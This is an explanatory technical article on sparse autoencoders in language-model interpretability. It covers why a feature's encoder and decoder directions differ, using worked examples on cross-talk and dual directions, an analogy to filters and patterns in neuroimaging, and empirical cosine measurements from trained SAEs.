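# Encoder and decoder directions for identifying the features of a sparse autoencoder

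## The two directions of a sparse autoencoder feature

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger model, usually a language model, as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned set. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how neural networks compute their outputs, train SAEs because their units are often easier to understand than the larger model's neurons. Each unit is a *feature* with two vectors. The *encoder direction* determines when the feature is active and how strongly. The *decoder direction* is what the feature adds to the sum when it is active. The two usually differ in trained SAEs, so anyone who refers to "the direction" of a feature has to choose one or keep both.

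### Concepts as directions

A language model handles text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it holds a list of numbers for every token, called the activation vector. In Pythia-70M, a small open model, the main activation vector is 512 numbers long. Trying to interpret such a vector one number (one neuron) at a time mostly fails. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes a single neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

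Perhaps, then, concepts correspond to directions that cut across the neurons. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors that stand for single words, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, state the general idea. If concept $j$ is present with strength $a_j$ and has direction $g_j$, the activation vector is

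$$x = \sum_j a_j\, g_j .$$

Only this last step has to be linear. Detecting a DNA sequence in a passage can take any amount of nonlinear computation, as long as the model represents the result as an amount of one vector. The vector $g_j$ is the *true direction* of the concept, if the concept has one. The hypothesis that real models work this way has a fair amount of support, but researchers know the true directions only in toy data, where they chose the directions themselves.

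A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $n$. Elhage and colleagues call a model's use of more concept directions than it has dimensions *superposition*. Because these directions overlap, one active concept looks like several others being slightly active, an effect called *interference*.

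"Toy Models of Superposition" opens with a toy network that has five concepts to store in two dimensions. When the concepts are active most of the time, training keeps the two most important ones at right angles and drops the other three. When each concept is absent 90% of the time, the network stores all five, arranged as the arms of a pentagon. Neighbouring arms are 72 degrees apart, so a concept present at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 along each neighbour. This arrangement works because rare concepts are seldom active at the same time, and because a nonlinear step can filter out some of the noise.

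If language models do the same, then finding their concepts means working backwards from many examples of $x$ to the strengths and the directions, both unknown. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) frame the problem this way and look for a learned set of vectors in which every true direction has a close match. Earlier researchers in signal processing and vision called this problem sparse dictionary learning. Even when all the directions are known, computing exactly which few of them make up a given $x$ is intractable in general. Bricken and colleagues chose the SAE, a fairly crude method, because it scales to billions of examples and because a more powerful method might recover information from the activations that the model itself cannot access.

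### The equations

An SAE with $m$ features takes an activation vector $x$ of length $n$, where $m$ is usually much larger than $n$. It first computes an activation for each feature, then adds up the results:

$$z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i\, d_i + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU keeps positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The vector $w_i$ is the encoder direction of feature $i$. Its dot product with $x$, plus the bias $b_i$, is the feature's score. The vector $d_i$ is the decoder direction, and the set of all decoder directions is the *dictionary*. The vector $b_{\text{dec}}$ is a fixed offset. Some versions, including the one in *Towards Monosemanticity*, subtract $b_{\text{dec}}$ from $x$ before encoding, but that only changes the value of $b_i$.

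The encoder direction $w$ and bias $b$ alone determine how active a feature is for a given input, and an active feature adds a multiple of the decoder direction $d$ to the reconstruction. As a made-up example in two dimensions, let $w = (0.9, -0.4)$, $b = -0.2$ and $d = (0.8, 0.6)$. For the input $(2, 1)$ the score is $1.8 - 0.4 - 0.2 = 1.2$, so the feature is active at 1.2 and adds $1.2d = (0.96, 0.72)$ to the reconstruction. For the input $(0, 2)$ the score is $-1$, so the feature stays off, even though the dot product of that input with $d$ is 1.2.

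Elhage and colleagues use the word "feature" for the concept in the model. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, use it only for the learned unit of the SAE, which need not stand for anything a person would recognise. The second usage is safer because it is often unclear whether a unit matches a concept.

Training adjusts all the vectors and biases to make a loss small on a large sample of activations:

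$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The squared distance penalises bad reconstruction. The sum of the activations is the sparsity penalty (an L1 penalty), which pushes most of the $z_i$ to zero on any one input, and $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the reconstruction error. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that without the penalty an SAE could copy its input well without separating it into features. Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer model, with dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, reached 16 million features on OpenAI's GPT-4. The encoder and decoder equations have hardly changed since, and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026)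 uses the same form.

The loss does not reward agreement between $w_i$ and $d_i$, and it has no term for what the larger model does with $x$. Because training never uses a feature's downstream effects, Bricken and colleagues treat those effects as an independent check on whether the feature is real.

The loss can be lowered without any gain in sparsity. Halving $w_i$ and $b_i$ while doubling $d_i$ leaves the reconstruction unchanged but halves the feature's share of the sparsity penalty, and repeating this shrinks the penalty toward zero. Most SAEs with this penalty therefore fix the length of every $d_i$ at 1. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes the alternative of multiplying each $z_i$ in the penalty by the length of $d_i$, so that moving scale from one vector to the other doesn't lower the penalty. With either method, the relative length of the two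 vectors is just a choice of scale, and the information is in their directions.

Newer SAEs also change the activation rule, partly because the L1 penalty makes activations too small. For example, if a single feature should be active at 1 and $\lambda = 1$, minimising $(1 - z)^2 + z$ gives $z = 1/2$. TopK, which Gao and colleagues adopted, keeps the $k$ largest scores on each input, sets the rest to zero and needs no sparsity penalty. JumpReLU, the subject of *Jumping Ahead*, gives each feature a threshold, passes scores above it unchanged and sets the others to zero. Under both rules, each feature still has one encoder direction and one decoder direction.

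### Comparing the vectors and intervening with them

The usual measure of how far two vectors agree is *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones, regardless of their lengths. For the made-up feature above it is about 0.49, an angle of 61 degrees. This value is realistic. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher who replicated the Anthropic work, measured a median of 0.5 between the two vectors of a feature. Such a value is far from 1, but it is also far from what chance would produce in high dimensions, since two random 512-dimensional vectors typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.04 of zero.

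An SAE can also have *tied weights*, meaning that the encoder matrix is the transpose of the decoder matrix, so $w_i = d_i$ for every feature. Cunningham and colleagues tied their weights for three reasons. They expected the direction that detects a feature and the direction that defines it to be nearly the same, tying halves the memory that the SAE needs, and it removes any ambiguity over which of the two is the learned direction. Gao and colleagues initialize the encoder as a copy of the decoder but let the two diverge during training.

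Researchers have three common ways of finding out what a feature does inside the model, and all three run through $d_i$.

*Ablation* removes a feature's contribution while the model runs. The experimenter replaces $x$ with $x - z_i d_i$, runs the rest of the model and records what changes. When Cunningham and colleagues ablated a feature that is active on apostrophes, the main effect was a lower score for "s" as the next token, which is consistent with the feature helping the model write "let's" and possessives.

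*Steering* adds a multiple of $d_i$ to the activations to change what the model writes. Bricken and colleagues used a similar method on a feature for Arabic script. They gave their model the opening "1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9,10" and held the feature at its highest observed value. The model's continuation was consistent with their interpretation of the feature.

The *logit lens* does not require running the model. A language model ends by multiplying its last activation vector by an output matrix $W_U$, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, or logit, for coming next. Bloom and Lin (2024), in *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, apply the same matrix directly to a feature's decoder direction. The product $W_U d_i$ shows which tokens the feature promotes and suppresses. This method skips every layer between the SAE and the output. That omits little in a one-layer model, but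 in a deep model, a feature that mainly provides input to later layers may show no readable pattern of tokens.

### Three jobs under one name

"Identifying a feature" can mean at least three things, and researchers do not always keep them apart.

Identifying a feature can mean saying what it stands for. The usual method is to collect the text on which the feature is active and look for what the examples share, often with a language model writing the description. For the Arabic feature, Bricken and colleagues found that Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. Evidence of this kind depends on the $z_i$, and so on the encoder.

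Researchers also need to tell whether two features are the same when they train a second SAE, with a new random seed or a larger dictionary, and want to know which features carried over. Bricken and colleagues looked for their Arabic feature in a second transformer, trained on the same data from a different random seed. They compared activations over about 41 million tokens and found a counterpart with a correlation of 0.91. Comparing encoder or decoder vectors would not have helped, because the coordinates of two separately trained models do not correspond. When both SAEs read the same model, comparing vectors by cosine similarity takes much less computation than comparing activations, but the result depends on which vectors are compared.

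The remaining job is to describe what the feature does to the model, using ablation, steering or the logit lens. Bricken and colleagues consider a decomposition useful only if its account of when a feature is active is consistent with its account of what the feature does downstream. Training does not guarantee this consistency, and a vector that works well for one of the three jobs may work badly for another.

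### The dispute

Much of the literature, including Bricken and colleagues and the paper on gated SAEs, defines a feature's direction as its decoder column. Nanda's comment on the Anthropic work gives the usual reason, which is that training shapes the encoder to avoid interference from similar features and the decoder to approximate the true direction. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, also describe the decoder alone as the usual choice, but they reject it. They treat a feature as the pair of vectors, either of which may carry a readable signal that the other lacks. *Query Lens* (2026) uses both vectors too, the encoder to find what activates a feature and the decoder to find what the feature promotes. The disagreement is partly about words, since nobody denies that the two vectors have different roles. The rest can be tested by measuring whether decoder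 directions are free of other features, and whether they are better than encoder directions for matching features across SAEs and predicting what a feature does downstream.

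## Why the best detector of a feature points away from the feature

If an SAE's decoder directions were perpendicular and of length 1, each would be a perfect detector of its own feature. Projecting $x = \sum_j z_j d_j$ onto $d_i$ would return $z_i$, since every other term has a dot product of zero with $d_i$. But an SAE has more features than dimensions, so its decoder directions can't all be perpendicular, and the projection also includes contributions from other active features. A better detector is perpendicular to those features' decoder directions, so it has to point in a different direction from $d_i$.

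### Two overlapping features

Take two features in a plane, with decoder directions $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$. Both have length 1 and their dot product is 0.6. Let feature 1 be active at 1 and feature 2 at 0.5, so that

$$x = d_1 + 0.5\,d_2 = (1.3,\ 0.4).$$

Projecting $x$ onto the two decoders gives 1.3 and 1.1, both too high. The excess is *cross-talk*, the part of one feature's score that comes from another active feature. Feature 1 receives $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$ from feature 2, and feature 2 receives $0.6 \times 1 = 0.6$ from feature 1, which more than doubles its score. An SAE that used these scores as activations would reconstruct $x$ as $1.3\,d_1 + 1.1\,d_2 = (1.96,\ 0.88)$, which is much larger than the input.

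A feature's *dual direction* removes the cross-talk. It is the vector that scores 1 on the feature's own decoder direction and 0 on those of the other active features. Here the two dual directions are

$$w_1 = (1,\ -0.75), \qquad w_2 = (0,\ 1.25).$$

The dot product of $w_1$ with $d_1$ is 1, and its dot product with $d_2$ is $0.6 - 0.6 = 0$. The dot products of $w_1$ and $w_2$ with $x$ are $1.3 - 0.3 = 1$ and $1.25 \times 0.4 = 0.5$, which are the correct activations.

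Each dual direction has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its own decoder, an angle of about 37 degrees. The two features look similar when compared by their decoders, which have a cosine similarity of +0.6, but opposed when compared by their encoders, which have a cosine similarity of −0.6.

The general case for two features follows the same steps. If the decoders have length 1 and dot product $\rho$, then

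$$w_1 = \frac{d_1 - \rho\, d_2}{1 - \rho^2}, \qquad \cos(w_1, d_1) = \sqrt{1 - \rho^2}, \qquad \cos(w_1, w_2) = -\rho .$$

The numerator is $d_1$ with its component along $d_2$ removed, and the denominator restores the score on $d_1$ to 1. A small overlap barely changes the encoder's direction. Its cosine with $d_1$ is 0.995 at $\rho = 0.1$ and falls to 0.5 at $\rho = 0.87$.

Real activations also contain something that the features do not account for. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, split any linear readout into three parts accordingly:

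$$w_i \cdot x = (w_i \cdot d_i)\, z_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot d_j)\, z_j + w_i \cdot \xi .$$

These are the signal, the cross-talk and the effect of the unexplained remainder $\xi$. Changing $w_i$ alters the cross-talk but not the overlaps among the $d_j$, so a separate encoder can help even when the dictionary stays the same.

The last term limits how far the encoder should turn away from the decoder. The dual direction has length $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, which is 1.25 in the example but 3.2 at $\rho = 0.95$, and a longer vector amplifies any noise in $x$. With noisy inputs, the most accurate linear detector therefore lies between the decoder and the dual, and it is closer to the decoder when the noise is large.

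### Adding a third feature

Now put the same two features in three dimensions, as $d_1 = (1, 0, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$, and add $d_3 = (0.6, 0, 0.8)$. If all three can be active together, feature 1's detector must score 0 on $d_3$ as well, so

$$w_1 = (1,\ -0.75,\ -0.75).$$

The cosine between feature 1's encoder and $d_1$ falls from 0.8 to 0.69. Adding feature 3 moved the encoder, although what feature 1 stands for and what it adds to the reconstruction are unchanged. Feature 2's encoder stays at $(0, 1.25, 0)$, even though $d_2$ and $d_3$ overlap by 0.36, because it already scores 0 on $d_3$. An encoder direction therefore depends on the whole set of features, in a way that pairwise overlaps alone do not reveal.

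For any number of active features the cosine has a simple form. Let $P d_i$ be the part of $d_i$ that some combination of the other active decoders can reproduce. Provided that the active decoders are linearly independent, the shortest dual direction satisfies

$$\cos(w_i, d_i) = \sqrt{1 - \lVert P d_i \rVert^2}.$$

If 40 features are active in a 768-dimensional space and their decoders point in random directions, the other 39 can reproduce about 39/768, or 5%, of the squared length of $d_i$, and the cosine between $d_i$ and its dual is about 0.97. Nanda's median cosine of 0.5 would require 75%. Chance overlaps among the features active on one input are therefore too small to explain that value by themselves. Either features that occur together overlap much more than random directions do, or something besides the dual of a single active set shapes the encoder.

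### One encoder for many active sets

The three-dimensional example has only three features, so the vector $(1, -0.75, -0.75)$ works for feature 1 whichever of the others are active. When there are more features than dimensions, not every feature can have a vector that works regardless of which others are active.

We can add a third feature direction, $d_3 = (0.6, -0.8)$, to the earlier example in the plane with $d_1 = (1,0)$ and $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$. The dual direction for feature 1 is $(1, -0.75)$ when features 1 and 2 are active, and $(1, +0.75)$ when features 1 and 3 are active. Using the wrong one is worse than using neither, because $(1, -0.75)$ scores 1.2 on $d_3$ but only 1 on $d_1$. An SAE has to use the same $w_1$ in both cases.

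What the best compromise looks like depends on how often each situation arises. Suppose features 2 and 3 are equally strong and never active together, and let $q_2$ and $q_3$ be the rates at which they accompany feature 1. Among vectors that score 1 on $d_1$, the one with the smallest average squared cross-talk is

$$w_1 = \left(1,\ -0.75\,\frac{q_2 - q_3}{q_2 + q_3}\right).$$

With equal rates, this direction is $(1, 0)$, the same as the decoder direction. If feature 2 accompanies feature 1 nine times as often as feature 3 does, it is $(1, -0.6)$, which has a cosine of 0.86 with $d_1$. The score on $d_2$ then falls to 0.12, but the score on $d_3$ rises to 1.08. So two SAEs with identical dictionaries could have different encoders because their training texts combined the same concepts in different proportions.

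Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, solve the version in which every other feature counts equally. The best fixed readout for feature $i$ is

$$w_i = \frac{\Sigma^{-1} d_i}{d_i \cdot \Sigma^{-1} d_i}, \qquad \Sigma = \sum_j d_j d_j^{\top}.$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ records how the dictionary spreads over the space. If it spreads evenly, $\Sigma$ is a multiple of the identity and $w_i$ points along $d_i$. The same paper derives a floor that no dictionary and no linear readout can beat. With $m$ features in $n$ dimensions, and every feature scoring 1 on its own decoder, the squared score on another feature's decoder averages at least

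$$\frac{m - n}{n(m - 1)} .$$

For 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, this floor is about 0.0012, which corresponds to a typical score of 0.035. Two random directions have a typical dot product of 0.036. Borobia and colleagues confirm that random dictionaries practically reach the floor. The 40 released matrices they measured, 24 of them SAE decoders, were all between 0.5% and 20% above it. An encoder's scores, averaged over all pairs, can therefore be almost no lower than chance. An encoder does better than chance by having low scores on the features that often occur with its own and high scores on those that rarely do.

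The ReLU does not remove the problem. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that no encoder made of one linear map and a ReLU can recover every sparse set of activations when features outnumber dimensions. The ReLU sets negative scores to zero, so they do no harm when feature $i$ is absent. But when feature $i$ is present, any positive or negative contribution from feature $j$ makes its activation wrong. Recovering all pairs exactly therefore requires $w_i \cdot d_j = 0$ for every $j \neq i$. With more decoders than dimensions, at least one $d_i$ is a linear combination of the others, so a $w_i$ that scores 0 on all the others must also score 0 on $d_i$.

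"Amortisation" in the title means using one learned formula for all inputs, whereas classical sparse coding solves a new optimisation problem for each. The amortisation gap is the resulting loss of accuracy, and *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) includes this gap in its definition of an SAE. O'Neill and colleagues call their theorem a worst-case result. It concerns exact recovery of every possible combination and is compatible with earlier proofs that a simple encoder finds the right active set with high probability when the activations follow a suitable random distribution.

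Their experiments give a rough size for the loss. They generated data from 16 known directions in 8 dimensions, with 3 active at a time, and gave each method the true dictionary, so that only the encoder had to be learned. An encoder with a hidden layer reached a correlation with the true activations nearly 10% higher than the standard SAE encoder did, and optimising the activations separately for each input did better still. This is a very small and crowded space, but the gap between the two encoders persisted when they trained both on known activations from 1,000 directions in 200 dimensions.

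### Where the cross-talk can go

A dual direction is only one way of dealing with cross-talk. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, work out the alternatives from an identity that any SAE satisfies. Let $r = x - \hat{x}$ be the reconstruction error, and take $b_{\text{dec}}$ as already subtracted from $x$, so that $x = \sum_j z_j d_j + r$. For an active feature, $z_i = w_i \cdot x + b_i$. Substituting the first equation into the second and moving everything to one side gives

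$$0 = (w_i \cdot d_i - 1)\, z_i \;+\; \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot d_j)\, z_j \;+\; b_i \;+\; w_i \cdot r .$$

The first term is the self-response mismatch, which is zero when the encoder's response to the feature's own decoder direction is exactly 1. The sum is the incoming cross-talk. The bias $b_i$ is the same on every input. The last term is the residual coupling, the encoder's response to the part of the input that the SAE failed to reconstruct.

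Because the four terms must add up to zero, the other three must cancel any cross-talk. When we projected onto decoders in the two-feature example, feature 1 had $w_1 = d_1$, no bias and activations of 1.3 and 1.1, so its self-response mismatch was 0 and its incoming cross-talk was $0.6 \times 1.1 = 0.66$. The reconstruction error was $(1.3, 0.4) - (1.96, 0.88) = (-0.66, -0.48)$, and its dot product with $d_1$ is −0.66, which cancels the cross-talk.

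Training works against that outcome, and two assumptions in the analysis rule it out. The first is that the set $S$ of active features stays fixed, so the encoder is a linear map plus a bias within that set. The second is that the activations are close to optimal for that set. Then $r$ is perpendicular to every active decoder direction, since otherwise raising or lowering some $z_i$ would reduce the error. (An L1 penalty breaks this slightly, leaving $d_i \cdot r$ at $\lambda/2$ instead of 0.) So when the encoder direction equals the decoder direction, the residual coupling vanishes and the cross-talk must appear elsewhere.

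Costa and Tolooshams start from the most restricted SAE, with tied weights, vectors of length 1 and no bias. Only the cross-talk term is left, and it must be zero by itself:

$$(D_S^{\top} D_S - I)\, z_S = 0,$$

where $D_S$ holds the active decoders as columns and $z_S$ their activations. With two active features this forces $\rho = 0$. With more, positive and negative overlaps could cancel on a single input, but not across inputs whose activations vary in every direction, so the decoders of features that are active together have to become perpendicular. The paper also derives this from the training dynamics. For two active features, one small gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the quantity $2\rho^2$ by approximately

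$$-8\,\eta\,\rho^2\, \lVert z_1 d_1 - z_2 d_2 \rVert^2,$$

which is never positive. Features that are never active together do not exert this pressure on each other, and their decoders can go on overlapping. There is a cost if the larger model's own directions for two co-occurring concepts overlap, because perpendicular decoders cannot match both of them.

Allowing a bias gives the SAE another option. Under the same assumptions, the bias that balances the identity on average is

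$$b_i = -\sum_{j \neq i} \rho_{ij}\, \mathbb{E}[z_j \mid i \text{ active}],$$

where $\rho_{ij} = d_i \cdot d_j$. This is the average cross-talk with its sign reversed. It works perfectly if the cross-talk is always the same. Suppose instead that feature 2 accompanies feature 1 only half the time, at strength 0.5. The average cross-talk is then 0.15, and with a bias of −0.15 feature 1's score is 1.15 when feature 2 is present and 0.85 when it is absent. The scores are right on average and wrong on every input.

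The encoder's length can do similar work. Let $c_i$ be the average cross-talk from the bias formula, without the minus sign, and let $\bar{z}_i$ be the average activation of feature $i$ when it is active. If $w_i = \alpha_i d_i$, with the direction still tied and no bias, the length that Costa and Tolooshams derive for balance on average comes to

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\bar{z}_i}{\bar{z}_i + c_i}.$$

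If feature 2 is active at 0.5 whenever feature 1 is active at 1, then $\alpha_1 = 1/1.3 = 0.77$, which reduces the inflated score of 1.3 to 1. But on an input with feature 1 alone, the score would be 0.77. Positive cross-talk shortens the encoder and negative cross-talk lengthens it.

Only a separate encoder direction can cancel cross-talk input by input while leaving the decoders free to overlap. For a fixed active set with linearly independent decoders, the ideal encoder is

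$$W_S = D_S\,(D_S^{\top} D_S)^{-1},$$

whose columns are the dual directions. Costa and Tolooshams note that different active sets have different duals, so a shared encoder can only approximate them jointly. They predict that $w_i \cdot d_j$ will be close to zero for pairs of features that are often and strongly active together, even where $d_i \cdot d_j$ is well above zero, and the SAEs that they trained fit that prediction.

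An ordinary SAE has all of these options at once, and nothing in the loss determines how it divides the cross-talk among them. Perpendicular decoders, a bias and a change of length all leave the cosine between encoder and decoder at 1, so a feature with a lot of cross-talk to handle can still have a high cosine. The theory is also local, so it does not cover the moments in training when features switch on or off, and the result about gradient steps concerns only two features and one input at a time. The theory also leaves out the encoder's other task, deciding whether a feature is active at all. In the two-feature example, an input of pure $d_2$ scores 0.6 on $d_1$, enough to switch feature 1 on by mistake unless the bias or the encoder direction prevents it.

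### Filters and patterns in neuroimaging

Brain researchers encountered the same distinction about a decade before SAEs became a common tool for studying language models. A typical study records activity in many channels, such as the electrodes on a person's scalp, and trains a linear classifier to tell two mental states apart. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) explains why a channel can have a large weight without carrying the signal, and warns that a surgeon who relied on such weights might cut in the wrong place.

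In their simplest example, channel 1 records the signal of interest plus a distractor such as the heartbeat, and channel 2 records only the distractor. Subtracting channel 2 from channel 1 recovers the signal exactly. A classifier that does this has weights $(1, -1)$, which are equally large on both channels although channel 2 contains none of the signal. In SAE terms, the signal's decoder direction is $(1, 0)$, the distractor's is $(1, 1)$, and the weights are the signal's dual direction.

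Haufe and colleagues distinguish a filter, the vector that extracts a signal, from a pattern, the vector that describes how strongly the signal appears in each channel. The filter corresponds to the encoder direction and the pattern to the decoder direction, which Nanda calls the detection and representation directions. A filter has to amplify the signal and suppress everything else. The pattern is the best vector for amplification, while suppression requires a vector as perpendicular as possible to the strongest disturbances. The filter's weights mix these two purposes, and nobody can separate them by looking at the filter alone.

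With the data at hand, though, one can recover the pattern. If $W$ holds the filters as columns, $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the data and $\Sigma_{\hat{s}}$ that of the extracted signals, then the patterns are the columns of

$$A = \Sigma_x\, W\, \Sigma_{\hat{s}}^{-1}.$$

This assumes that the part of the data the extracted signals don't explain is uncorrelated with them. For a single signal, the formula reduces to $\Sigma_x w$, up to scale.

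In another of their examples, two conditions have average recordings of $(1.5, 0)$ and $(-1.5, 0)$, so only channel 1 differs between them, but the noise in the two channels is correlated. The optimal classifier has weights proportional to $(1, 2)$, with the larger weight on channel 2, which alone carries no information about the condition. The classifier's output has a correlation of 0.92 with the true condition, against 0.83 for channel 1 alone, so the weight on channel 2 helps. If the conditions are equally common, the covariance matrix of the data has rows $(3.27, -0.30)$ and $(-0.30, 0.15)$. Multiplying this matrix by the filter $(1, 2)$ gives the pattern $(2.67, 0)$, which correctly places the whole signal in channel 1. The cosine between the filter and the pattern is 0.45, about as low as the values that Nanda found for SAE features.

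When there are as many signals as channels, the formula becomes $A = (W^{\top})^{-1}$. It converts the encoders $(1, -0.75)$ and $(0, 1.25)$ from the two-feature example into the decoders $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. Filters and patterns point in the same direction only in special cases, mainly when the channels are uncorrelated and equally variable, and Haufe and colleagues remark that channels in real brain data are hardly ever uncorrelated. Their conversion has since become routine. For instance, *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it to magnetic recordings of the brain with a standard software package, but uses only the sizes of the values because arbitrary choices, such as how the classes are labelled, can affect their signs.

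Training an SAE already performs the conversion. Haufe and colleagues point out that $A$ is also the matrix that, multiplied by the extracted signals, best reproduces the data in the least-squares sense. The reconstruction term of the SAE loss trains the decoder to solve the same problem. So for a given encoder, the best decoder directions are the patterns of the signals it extracts, leaving aside the constraint on the lengths of the decoder vectors.

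Haufe and colleagues stress that a pattern is only as correct as the decomposition behind it. For example, an SAE might have an encoder that detects concept 1 perfectly but no feature for concept 2. If concept 2 is present at half strength whenever concept 1 is, and seldom otherwise, the least-squares decoder for the concept 1 feature is close to $d_1 + 0.5\,d_2$. The decoder then includes part of another concept's direction. This also happens in absorption, where a specific feature's decoder includes the direction of a more general feature.

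## How far apart the two directions are in trained autoencoders

Researchers mostly report typical cosine similarities between 0.5 and 0.8 for a feature's encoder and decoder directions, or angles between 60 and 37 degrees. The values vary with the language model, the layer and how the SAE was trained. Interference explains part of the difference between the two directions, and a controlled experiment supports that explanation. But other things also change the angle, so a single cosine is hard to interpret.

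### From one-layer models to Gemma and Llama

Bricken and colleagues noticed that the encoder matrix was not the transpose of the decoder matrix in their SAEs, which were trained on the activations of the 512 neurons in the MLP layer of a one-layer transformer. (The MLP layer processes each token separately.) As in the two-feature example, features with similar decoder directions had encoder directions offset from each other, which reduced cross-talk between the features.

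The well-known median cosine of 0.5 comes from a small SAE that Nanda trained on the activations of the 2,048 MLP neurons in another one-layer model. The cosines seemed to form two groups, a large one around 0.5 and another around 0.75, and Nanda did not know why. His median excludes about 60% of the dictionary, the features that are active on fewer than one token in 10,000. The encoder directions of these features are nearly the same as one another, but their decoder directions are not.

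Liu and Deng measured SAEs trained on much larger models, using Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind, and Llama Scope, a similar collection for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. These SAEs read the residual stream, the main activation vector that passes from layer to layer. For Gemma-2-9B, the mean cosine in a layer is about 0.8, but drops to about 0.55 in the early layers. For Llama-3.1-8B, it is well below the Gemma values at every depth. Liu and Deng used these figures to show that comparing both vectors with the model's vocabulary is not redundant.

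They also describe the relation between the two vectors as bimodal, and cite Brzozowski's *Bimodality of Sparse Autoencoder Features is Still There and Can Be Fixed* (2025) as independent documentation. Their own plot gives the mean, median and middle half of the features in each layer. These statistics cannot show whether there are two groups, so the plot neither confirms nor contradicts what Nanda saw.

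At a cosine of 0.8, only 64% of the encoder's squared length lies along the decoder. At 0.5, the share is 25%. Chance overlap does not explain the Gemma figure or Nanda's. If 100 active features pointed in random directions in Gemma-2-9B's 3,584 dimensions, the cosine between a decoder and its dual would be about 0.99.

The gap between Gemma and Llama could come from the language models or from the SAEs, and the two collections of SAEs differ in too many ways to tell which. The Llama dictionaries have 32,768 features and the Gemma ones 16,384, and the two teams used different activation rules and training procedures. A larger dictionary may contain more features with close neighbours, which would lower the cosine if interference is the cause.

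### Separating the encoder from the decoder under controlled conditions

In a more controlled comparison, Costa and Tolooshams varied how far the encoder could depart from the decoder while keeping the language model, data and dictionary size the same. Their SAEs read the residual stream after layer 8 of Pythia-160M, a small open model with 768-dimensional activations. Each SAE had 16,384 features, with about 40 active on a typical token.

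They tested four kinds of SAE. TopK and JumpReLU follow the rules described earlier. BatchTopK picks the highest scores across a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens get more than 40 features and others fewer. A Matryoshka SAE must also reconstruct its input from smaller, nested parts of the dictionary, starting with the first 512 features.

For each kind, the strictest version had tied weights and no encoder bias. Other versions kept the encoder direction tied but added a bias, a free encoder length, or both. The last version had separate encoder directions and no bias. Every SAE was trained on 200 million tokens, and the measurements come from another 2 million tokens.

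Costa and Tolooshams focused on pairs of features that are often and strongly active together. Most pairs are rarely active together. If 40 of 16,384 features are active at a time and all are equally common, a given pair is active together on about 6 tokens per million, or 12 times in the whole test set. An average over all pairs therefore mostly measures overlaps that have no effect. During training, overlap across the whole dictionary rose, while interference between features that were active together fell from an early peak.

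With tied weights of length 1, the overlap $d_i \cdot d_j$ equals the encoder's response $w_i \cdot d_j$. In the strictest SAEs, this number was near zero or negative for pairs with heavy joint use. When the encoder was not tied to the decoder, the decoder overlaps of these pairs shifted towards positive values, while the encoder responses stayed in a narrow band around zero. This happened in all four kinds of SAE.

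This is good evidence that encoder directions differ from decoder directions because this reduces cross-talk. The result is also hard to explain as a side effect of looking only at features that are often active together, because that selection should favour positive responses. If $w_i \cdot d_j$ is positive, feature $j$ raises feature $i$'s score and so helps to switch it on. The measured responses were close to zero.

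The separate encoders had no bias, unlike those of most SAEs, so their directions may have had to compensate for its absence. Most results come from a single random seed per setting. As Costa and Tolooshams point out, responses near zero for many pairs do not prove that the encoder is the exact dual for every set of active features. The responses also compare one feature's encoder with another's decoder, so they cannot be converted into the cosines reported by Nanda and by Liu and Deng.

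In the versions with tied directions, the learned biases were close to the values the theory predicts, which would cancel the average cross-talk. The mean discrepancy was 0.04 to 0.05 for TopK and BatchTopK and 0.11 to 0.14 for JumpReLU and Matryoshka. The encoder lengths matched their predicted values about equally well.

### How much the features interact

Costa and Tolooshams also measured how much of the reconstruction comes from overlap between features. Leaving out the fixed offset, and with decoder directions of length 1,

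$$\lVert \hat{x} \rVert^2 = \sum_i z_i^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} (d_i \cdot d_j)\, z_i z_j .$$

The left side is the reconstruction's energy. The first sum is what that energy would be if the features were all perpendicular, and the second is the interference. In the earlier example, with an overlap of 0.6 and activations of 1 and 0.5, the energy is $1 + 0.25 + 0.6 = 1.85$. The interference term, 0.6, is about a third of the total.

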